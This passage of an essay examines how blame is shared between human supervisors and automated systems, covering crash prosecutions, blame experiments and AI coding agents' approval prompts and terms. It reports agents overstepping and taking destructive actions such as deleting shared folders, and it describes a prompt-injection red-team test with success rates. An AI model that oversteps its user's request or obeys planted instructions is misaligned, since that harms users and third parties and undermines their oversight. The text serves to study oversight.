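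People who supervise a machine may also judge themselves differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone get into trouble ten times. Each time they had seven seconds to choose an action. A support system left some of them six actions and others four, two or one. In the last round the drone crashed whatever they chose. Those with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The study did not measure how much outsiders would blame them.

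A company could therefore make its supervisors feel responsible by leaving them two buttons, even if neither button works. Elish's worry that people who blame themselves never complain would then apply to these supervisors.

### When the machine gets more of the blame

In other experiments, people blamed the machine more than the human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 British and American participants about a user who asks an AI agent to make money, which the agent does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the agent's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

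Their next study, with about 160 participants, varied who had decided what. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, the user's blame score was 87 and the agent's was 47. When the agent had chosen the method, the agent again got more blame, 74 to the user's 50. Blame followed control fairly closely in this study, going mainly to whoever had chosen the crime.

But when the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story also included the AI's developer, participants rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI did not fall.

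Some driving studies also conflict with the findings of Awad and colleagues. Carro and Lagnado cite work by Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025) in which people blamed autonomous vehicles more than humans.

A machine's involvement can reduce the blame placed on a person. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), 113 students each messaged a partner by phone and tried to agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and, in half the chats, refused to agree on anything. Some students used an ordinary messaging app, and the others used one in which an AI suggested replies.

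After a failed chat on the ordinary app, students put 83.5% of the responsibility on their partner. On the app with AI suggestions, they put 64% on the partner and some of the rest on the AI, while their own share hardly changed. The partner had not used any of the AI's suggestions, so students blamed the AI for rudeness it had nothing to do with. The groups were small, at 24 students each. Also, only students on the AI app could choose "AI" as an answer, and some people will put a few points on any option they see.

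### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears if we look at what the human had done in each story.

| Study | What the human did | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Failed to steer away from a pedestrian | The human, by 2.6 to 17.5 points |
| Beckers and colleagues | Failed to take over when told to | The human, by about 56 to 65 points |
| Carro and Lagnado | Ordered an AI agent to hack accounts | The human, by 39 points |
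| Carro and Lagnado | Asked an AI agent to make money | The AI, by 24 to 33 points |

People blamed the human when the human had broken a rule or failed at an assigned job, and blamed the AI more when the human had only made an innocent request. If this pattern holds, a user who asks an agent to make money and leaves it alone may get less blame than one whose employer has told her to watch it, even if neither could have stopped the hacking. But the table compares different stories and different people, so this is a guess that needs testing in a single experiment.

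How much people blame a human also depends on who else they can blame. The user was blamed less when the developer was included, and the students' chat partners were probably blamed less because the AI was an option. Courts have fewer options because software cannot be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this limit with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, such as an AI system deleting a business's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault and divided the fault again.

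Just over a third of the participants (36%) put some fault on the AI at first. Three of them gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, then moved the AI's 15% in quite different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One moved it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One shared it out in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
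| One moved it to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the user or the victim. Usually they got no more than a proportional share, but in 27% they got more. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its software would object to the 73%, while someone who thinks the AI's share should simply drop out would object only to the 27%.

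### How much blame would be the right amount

An experiment in which people blame the human more than the machine shows a bias only if there is a standard for how much blame the human deserves, and Awad and colleagues do not supply one. Equal blame is not clearly the right standard, even though their human and machine make the same mistake, because a machine cannot deserve blame. The blame that participants assigned to the car presumably stands for blame of its maker, and people disagree about how a driver's lapse compares with an engineer's.

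Beckers and colleagues propose that a driver's responsibility should be no greater than her ability to control the car. This standard works for an attentive driver who gets one second's warning, but not for a drunk driver, who is to blame for an earlier choice. It is also hard to apply to participants' ratings, because the ability and responsibility scales measure different things. A participant can rate Robyn's ability at 40 and her responsibility at 80 without contradicting herself.

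Comparing the same person in two situations avoids some of this. The employee in Nyilasy and colleagues' story did the same work with an AI as with a human, which is arguably a reason to blame the employee equally in both cases. However, a human teammate can deserve half the blame for a joint mistake and an AI cannot, so someone else has to answer for that half. It might be the employee, but it could just as easily be the bank or the company that sold the AI.

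The simplest standard for judging blame is what each party could have done. In the drone experiment, no available action would have prevented the last crash. Participants with several actions felt more responsible than those with one, though they had no more power over it. They didn't know that they couldn't have prevented the crash, so they could reasonably wonder whether they had chosen badly, but an outsider who knew all the facts would have no such excuse for blaming them.

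Tacconelli and colleagues asked doctors as well as the public what a reasonably careful doctor could have done, which is the standard the law uses. Like the public, the 248 German physicians thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. So the public's view of that case was not just a layperson's mistake, although experts can share the public's biases.

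### Whether stories predict verdicts

Awad and colleagues expected juries to assign carmakers too little blame when the driver and the car both make mistakes, and suggested that federal safety rules might have to compensate. The jury in *Benavides* assigned Tesla a third of the fault, but one verdict can't show whether the prediction was right, particularly because the driver, George McGee, had been reaching for his phone.

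Surveys also differ from trials, because participants typically read a short story and answer alone within minutes, while jurors hear witnesses from both sides and have to agree with each other. The radiology researchers used invented cases because real ones are hard to study, since most malpractice claims settle out of court and the others take years. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, lists the inability to predict real-world outcomes among the follow-up's limitations.

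Real juries may also pay more attention to the consequences of their answers than survey participants do. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants how much money the victim would get under various legal rules, including rules that give a victim nothing above a certain share of the fault. Participants rarely moved the victim's share across such a limit. But the same paper cites a study of actual verdicts by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would leave the victim with nothing. The study doesn't prove that the rule caused the difference, since states differ in other ways. If the rule did cause it, an injured driver in Florida might do better with a real jury than surveys suggest.

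The experiments are probably more useful for finding out which facts change people's minds. When the Brown researchers told participants how often the AI wrongly gave a scan the all-clear, the share who sided against a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had also missed fell from a half to a third. Beckers and colleagues did not tell their participants how badly people supervise automation, and they do not know whether doing so would have changed the answers. A lawyer defending an attentive driver who had hit a parked truck could try telling the jury about the attentive drivers who crashed in Volvo's test-track experiments.

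## Who is prosecuted after a crash

Criminal charges are the most severe form of blame. Unlike blame from survey participants, they can send a driver to prison, though a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. American prosecutors have charged several people who were supervising automation when somebody died, but they do not appear to have charged any company with causing such a death.

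### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator whose job was to supervise the software, was in the driver's seat. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

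The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept going |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not in its path | Kept going |
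| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Kept going |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in its path | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in its path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in its path | Held off emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in its path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her movement. It therefore treated her as stationary, or predicted that she would travel along the next lane, while she was walking into the car's path.

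Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert her when the wait began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car slowed only gently, although braking hard would have made the impact less severe. Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had deactivated both. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced.

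The car therefore depended on Vasquez in an emergency. Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each test car to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no safety division of its own and no formal safety plan.

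Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", as quoted in Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. It may well have seemed that way to her, since video from inside the car showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. Fortune reported that she was watching a video. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her response was too late, though it was faster than the average of 2.14 seconds for Level 2 drivers in takeover experiments.

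The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The distances support this. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, travelling at just under 45 miles an hour. An operator who noticed Herzberg then and took 2.14 seconds to respond would have covered about 141 feet before braking. Given the grip police measured on that road, the car would have needed about 73 more feet to stop, leaving nearly 30 feet to spare.

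### How blame settled on Vasquez

Tempe's police chief said soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault. The NTSB did not adopt its full report until 20 months later. The chief's statement fits Elish's observation that early explanations of an accident tend to favour the machine.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors, so someone who read just the probable cause would not learn of them. Uber had assessed risks poorly, overseen its operators ineffectively, and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and "probable cause" is not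 a legal verdict.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and did not charge Uber. The charge carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

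Because the case ended in a plea, we don't know how a jury would have weighed her phone use against Uber's decisions. A defendant facing at least a year in prison has good reason to accept probation even if she has a decent defence, and a prosecutor who doubts his case has good reason to offer it.

### Drivers using Autopilot and BlueCruise

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash involving partial automation (Krisher and Dazio, 2022). A Tesla engineer testified that no one had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot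 Collision*.

Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, which let him accept conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge gave him two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a hospital and morgue programme, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists*.

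That December, Fortune (2023) reported that Aziz Riad would also have to pay $23,000 in restitution. In the same week, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix the defective system that was supposed to keep Autopilot drivers attentive. A jury might have wanted to know about the defect, but Riad had given up his trial months before the recall. The recall does not prove that better monitoring would have made him brake.

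The BlueCruise prosecution followed the Philadelphia crash of 3 March 2024, in which a Ford hit two stationary vehicles and killed two men. The driver, Dimple Patel, a 23-year-old pre-med student, turned herself in that September. The charges included homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and involuntary manslaughter. At the end of March 2026 the case still had no trial date (Newsday (2026)).

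A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash put Patel's alcohol level at 0.126, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Another sample, which police obtained with a warrant, measured 0.078 and contained cannabis. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08 within two hours of driving.

Her lawyer, Zak Goldstein, pointed out in IMPO's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash* that the law requires drunk driving to have caused the death. If a driving system failed, he argued, the crash might not be a homicide of this kind even if the driver was drunk. This defence could matter in other cases. He had not seen any Pennsylvania case on the question.

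The NTSB's findings don't help this defence much. Investigators found no mechanical fault in the Ford, and thought its warning and braking systems probably couldn't handle a stationary vehicle at night when the car was travelling at highway speed. They also found that Patel had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the vehicles. Ford's design is easier to criticise than this car's performance, because Ford allowed hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits. Patel was speeding through one of these zones.

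The San Antonio crash eight days earlier involved the same model of Ford, the same system and another stationary car, but police found no sign that the driver was drunk. Newsday mentioned a criminal charge only against the Philadelphia driver. If the San Antonio driver was not charged, alcohol probably explains much of the difference.

### Two crashes from the summer of 2026

Michael Butler, the driver in Katy, Texas, is a different kind of defendant because he is accused of overriding the automation. Investigators say he rolled through a stop sign and pressed the accelerator when the car was supposed to turn left, according to ABC7 San Francisco. A judge set his bond at $150,000. To convict him of manslaughter in Texas, prosecutors must prove recklessness, which means he knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The phone searches about Full Self-Driving being "too timid" may matter as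 much as the pedal data, since they suggest a reason to press the accelerator on purpose. If a jury believes that he passed out, the charge will be hard to prove.

On 22 August, a Tesla ran off Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and slid into an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, according to 6abc's *1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (2026). Two months later, Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) reported that Tesla had told NHTSA its driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". There appears to be no public report of a charge against the Tesla's driver.

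Carmakers must report a fatal crash if the driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so Tesla's report doesn't show that the software steered the car off the road. The driver could have taken over before he lost control. But a prosecutor deciding whether to charge him would want to know whether he or the software was steering, and the police didn't mention driver assistance in their account.

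### Why the charges fall on drivers

One reason is that legislatures have written vehicular manslaughter and homicide by vehicle as crimes of driving, and at Level 2 the driver is the human, whatever the software is doing. Tesla's software was steering in Gardena, but Aziz Riad was legally the only driver. Britain's immunity for the user of a self-driving car will change this, though not for Level 2 drivers. But the definition of a driver can't be the whole explanation, because negligent homicide, the original charge against Vasquez, does not require the defendant to have been driving.

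A prosecutor also has to prove a guilty state of mind, and the evidence is much easier to get for a driver than for an engineer. A camera filmed Vasquez looking down, a hospital tested Patel's blood, and Butler consented to a search of his phone. In each case the evidence concerned one person and the hours around the crash. To show that an engineer was reckless, investigators would have to establish what he knew months or years earlier, mostly from emails and test results that his employer holds.

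The engineer may also have made only one of several decisions that mattered. Suppose that at Uber one engineer chose the one-second delay, relying on the operator to brake; another switched off Volvo's emergency braking, thinking that two braking systems might interfere with each other; and a manager removed the second operator, believing that one attentive person was enough. Perhaps none of them was careless enough to be guilty of a crime, but together they left Herzberg's life dependent on whether Vasquez was watching the road.

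### What a prosecutor would have to prove against a company

Charging the company avoids having to choose one of these people, but the prosecutor must still show that somebody's conduct counts as the company's own. Some courts hold a company responsible for any crime an employee commits in the course of the job and for the company's benefit, while others look for a senior manager who ordered or tolerated the conduct. A court may also refuse to let the prosecutor combine what several employees each partly knew to prove what the company knew.

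For a charge like manslaughter, the prosecutor would usually have to show that the company disregarded a serious risk of death and that its conduct fell far below what a reasonable company would have done. Uber could have replied that it knew its software made mistakes and had hired operators for that reason. The prosecutor's best answer would have been that Uber then cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and did too little to make sure the remaining one was watching.

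Causation would also have been disputed. Uber would have argued that Herzberg died because Vasquez was looking at her phone. A prosecutor could have answered that Uber should have guarded against exactly that kind of inattention. According to Fortune, Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This shows that the problem could be fixed, but a fix found after the crash is weak evidence that the engineers were reckless before it.

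A company can be convicted, at least in France, where an appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France over Flight 447. But the conviction took almost 17 years and is not final, and the maximum fine was €225,000 each. If the verdict in *Benavides* stands, Tesla will owe roughly a thousand times as much. A prosecutor with a limited budget could reasonably decide to pursue drunk drivers instead.

### Scapegoats or careless drivers

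Elish treats the Uber safety driver as a moral crumple zone, and the pattern of prosecutions seems to support her. The people in the driver's seat faced prison, while the companies that designed the systems faced lawsuits, recalls and recommendations. But prosecutors may have charged these people because they were unusually careless, and civil law and regulators may be the right way to deal with companies.

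| Supervisor | What he or she did, or allegedly did | The maker's part | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez, Tempe | Looked at her phone | Delayed braking, switched off Volvo's system, used one operator | Guilty plea to endangerment, probation |
| Aziz Riad, Gardena | Did not brake for a red light at 74 mph | Inadequate monitoring, later the subject of a recall | No-contest plea to manslaughter, probation |
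| Patel, Philadelphia | Drove drunk and too fast, probably looking at a phone | Allowed hands-free driving in work zones | Pending in March 2026 |
| Butler, Katy | Floored the accelerator, for disputed reasons | The car obeyed the pedal | Charged with manslaughter in July 2026 |
| Ford driver, San Antonio | Looked at the car's screen | Monitoring that a brief glance could reset | No reported charge |
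| Tesla driver, Vineland | Lost control, for unknown reasons | Driver assistance on within 30 seconds of impact | No reported charge |

The carelessness explanation fits the drivers better. The allegations against Patel and Butler go well beyond a lapse in supervision, and both would probably face charges if they had done the same in ordinary cars. Vasquez is a harder case because the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which suggests that many people in her job would have become distracted too. But Uber was paying her to watch the road, and she had put her phone by the console at the start of the trip.

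Aziz Riad comes closest to being punished for poor supervision alone. Autopilot was on, and the reported case against him rests on the car's speed and his failure to brake. But any attentive driver would expect to deal with a freeway exit and a red light. His sentence was also far below the maximum, so the judge may have taken the car's part in the crash into account.

Carelessness explains less well why the companies avoid criminal charges. Drivers can be sued too, so civil law doesn't explain why only drivers are prosecuted. Regulators have also been fairly lenient with some makers. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and Ford responded to its BlueCruise findings by promising to take them "under serious consideration" and noting that investigators had found no equipment failures, according to KTVZ. In Tempe, Uber's safety failings were serious enough that charging the company would not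 have been absurd, even if a conviction was unlikely. It can be fair to prosecute Vasquez and still unfair that nobody else was criminally charged.

To help settle whether automation makes prosecution more likely, researchers could compare Aziz Riad with, say, 100 people who ran a red light at over 70 miles an hour in ordinary cars and killed someone. If most of them went to prison, he was probably treated more leniently because he was using Autopilot. If most got probation or were never charged, he may have been treated harshly because his case was new and drew attention.

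### The cases that are missing

The known prosecutions can't show how often supervisors are charged, because they are not a sample of all crashes. Ford reported 35 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. Patel's is the only known prosecution among those three, but the NTSB warned that the federal database probably misses many crashes, partly because carmakers often don't learn of them.

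Reporters are also more likely to notice a manslaughter charge than a decision not to bring one, which makes prosecution look more common than it is. But prosecutions involving automation can also be undercounted. If police don't know that driver assistance was on, as may have happened in Vineland, nobody would count a charge against the driver as one of them.

A charge against Tesla or Ford over a death would be international news, so one would probably have been noticed. The evidence that neither company has faced such a charge is therefore stronger than any evidence of how often drivers do.

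## Approval prompts and responsibility clauses in AI agent products

The user of an AI agent has normally accepted responsibility before anything goes wrong, by agreeing to the terms of service, whereas a driver usually learns after a crash how much she will be blamed.

Suppose Ruth, a professional programmer, pays $20 a month for a coding agent and asks it to tidy up a project. The agent finds some old folders on a server that her whole team uses and prompts her to approve a command that would delete them. She has approved sixty commands since lunch, and she approves this one too. Two colleagues lose a week's work. Ruth had about one second to react in the car, but here she could take as long as she liked, and nothing would have happened if she had refused.

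### What users agree to

The AI company Anthropic says its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover its coding agent, Claude Code, on individual plans. The terms make users in the United States responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever the software does on their behalf. These users also acknowledge that the actions may not "operate as you intended". Read together, the two clauses make users responsible even for things they didn't mean the agent to do.

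OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is more specific about supervision. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what their agents do and buy, and for providing "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions and messages. The standard is sensible, but Ruth can't tell from it how much checking is enough, and if something goes wrong it will be easy to argue that she did too little.

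Cursor, a coding assistant whose website now uses the name Grok Build, has had a feature that runs code without asking. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, anyone who turns it on accepts all the risks, including lost data and system outages. Business products can have similar clauses. Under the *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, the customer is responsible for all uses that result directly or indirectly from the customer's access.

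In April 2026, the Loyal Agents project compared the consumer terms of four AI assistants and found that all four put the risk on the user. The table's details for Gemini and Grok come from that comparison.

| Product | Who is responsible | What the company disclaims | The most it will owe the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | The user, for "all Actions" | Warranties, including accuracy and reliability | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
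| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | The user, for agents' actions and purchases | Warranties, including error-free service | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Gemini (Google) | The user, for her account | Warranties and professional advice | Twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Grok (xAI) | The user, at her sole risk | Warranties | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater |
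| Cursor | The user, for code that runs without her confirming it | Warranties for beta features | Nothing, for beta features |

If an agent destroyed $50,000 worth of Ruth's own work after she had subscribed for a year, she could claim at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI under these terms. Courts might not enforce every such clause, and the companies make the limits subject to local law. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain the same clause about "all Actions" but do not limit the company's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

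The US version also contains an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If Ruth's agent damaged a stranger's database and the stranger sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask Ruth to pay. As a driver, she had promised only to pay attention. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

Companies also give some indemnities, mostly to business customers. OpenAI covers claims that its models' output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Anthropic has covered copyright claims against its commercial customers since January 2024, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. These indemnities are for infringement claims, so they would not help a business whose agent had deleted the wrong folders.

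### How an approval prompt works

When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The user saw the proposed action and allowed or refused it. Claude Code did not ask before reading or searching files, because that changes nothing.

She can also allow a whole class of commands in advance by choosing "don't ask again" or writing a rule. A narrow rule might let the agent run a program that tidies code layout. A broad one might let it run any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Another setting turns off all the prompts.

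Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that on 14 August 2026 a different default, auto mode, began to apply to new sessions on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them within the project need no check. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a second AI system, called a classifier, which decides whether they can go ahead. It checks for actions that are destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return.

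OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar "Auto-review" mode and a "Full Access" mode. With settings like these, Ruth could work all afternoon without seeing an approval prompt.

### How often people refuse

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an earlier article, it reported 93%. Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. That suggests they pay more attention to plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

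In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline like those in vigilance research. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with their own files at stake may do better. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. But the classifier also did far better than the testers in Anthropic's less flattering figures, where an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

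Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Many people had stopped answering prompts before the default changed. By June 2026, 62% of users had switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

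### How many mistakes a user would catch

A 97% approval rate is consistent with both careful review and random refusal. Suppose Ruth answers 1,000 prompts in a month, 10 of them for harmful commands, and refuses 30. If she reads and understands every command, those 30 can include all 10 harmful ones. If she refuses at random, they will include 0.3 harmful ones on average, or about one every three months.

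The experiment helps to narrow this down:

| Who decides | Harmful commands stopped, out of 10 | Harmful commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, refusing 3% at random | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| An average tester | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| The classifier | 8.9 | 1.1 |

The approval rate sets an upper limit on how many harmful commands a user can have caught. If 50 of 1,000 commands were harmful, a user who refused only 30 would let at least 20 through, however carefully she chose.

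In Volvo's experiments, 28% of the drivers crashed, so a crash was weak evidence of carelessness. About 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command, so Ruth's approval is even weaker evidence that she is more careless than other people. Unlike the drivers, who had only moments to realise that the car would not stop, Ruth could have read the command. Reading one command is easy, but few people seem to read sixty in an afternoon when the first fifty-nine were fine.

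### Letting the agent run

People give an AI agent more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

This looks like the driver whose trust grows with each uneventful trip. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still monitoring it. Part of the increase probably comes from approving fewer steps individually, since someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt. The reasons for interrupting were also often mundane. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical details or corrections, and in 17% the agent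 was slow, stuck or doing too much.

A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. When the work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing each step, which would have prevented the loss of Ruth's colleagues' folders.

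The agent can also stop and ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A Level 2 car that follows the wrong lane lines doesn't warn the driver in this way. But an agent that is confident and wrong won't ask either, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

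### Twice the output at one company

Programmers have another chance to catch an agent's mistakes. They normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. If the change turns out to be bad, someone can undo it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per developer had grown by a factor of 2.09. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes had not risen.

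Human review became less common over the same period. By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Of every 1,000 pull requests at the start, about 110 had no human review. By the end, there were about 3,100 for every original 1,000, and roughly 990 of those had none.

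The study can't establish that human review had never caught much, even though reversals did not become a larger share of changes when people reviewed less. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the new code may have been better. People also revert a change only if they notice a problem, which may take longer in code that nobody has read. He and colleagues point out that many defects and incidents don't lead to reversals, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. The number of reversals can also grow while their share stays steady. If 2% of changes were reversals throughout, there would have been 20 among the first 1,000 changes and 62 among the later 3,100.

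Reviewers did examine AI-written code. After the doubling goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. But there were too many pull requests for the people available to review them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline at other companies, using data from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, the rate of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. Since both fell, AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers also use AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, so a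 reviewer may be relying on one AI's account of code written by another.

These studies are about what happens after the agent has finished, and none of them measured approval prompts. A colleague who reviews Ruth's code the next morning can't bring back folders that the agent deleted the day before.

### The agent user and the driver

| | Level 2 driver | User of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often a second or two | Unlimited at a prompt, but possibly none without one |
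| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a crash | Usually possible |
| Seeing the system's reasons | Sees the road, but little of what the software has detected | Can read the command and the agent's explanation |
| Choice of settings | Mainly when and where to switch it on | What the agent can reach and which actions need approval |

The agent user seems much better placed in this comparison, and she is when she is answering a prompt. Ruth had all the time she needed and a button that worked. The handoff problem hardly applies to her because the agent, unlike the truck, waits for an answer.

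Her ability to undo mistakes is an advantage, but a limited one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, based on Claude's reading of nearly a million actions, many of them trivial. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. Even a reversible mistake can do harm until somebody notices it.

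Ruth also may not be able to see the agent's actual reasons. The agent explains itself in fluent English, but a mistaken agent can give a persuasive explanation for a bad action. Ruth reads the agent's messages before she clicks, while Anthropic hides them from its classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

Web pages and files can also contain planted instructions meant to hijack an agent, an attack known as prompt injection that especially matters for agents that use a web browser. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, an outside firm tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None worked on three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% of attempts worked on an OpenAI model in Codex's Auto-review mode, which OpenAI has since updated. A user could approve a purchase without knowing that a stranger's hidden text had prompted it. Drivers who supervise automated cars have to deal with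 leftover road paint, but they rarely face deliberate attempts to fool the car.

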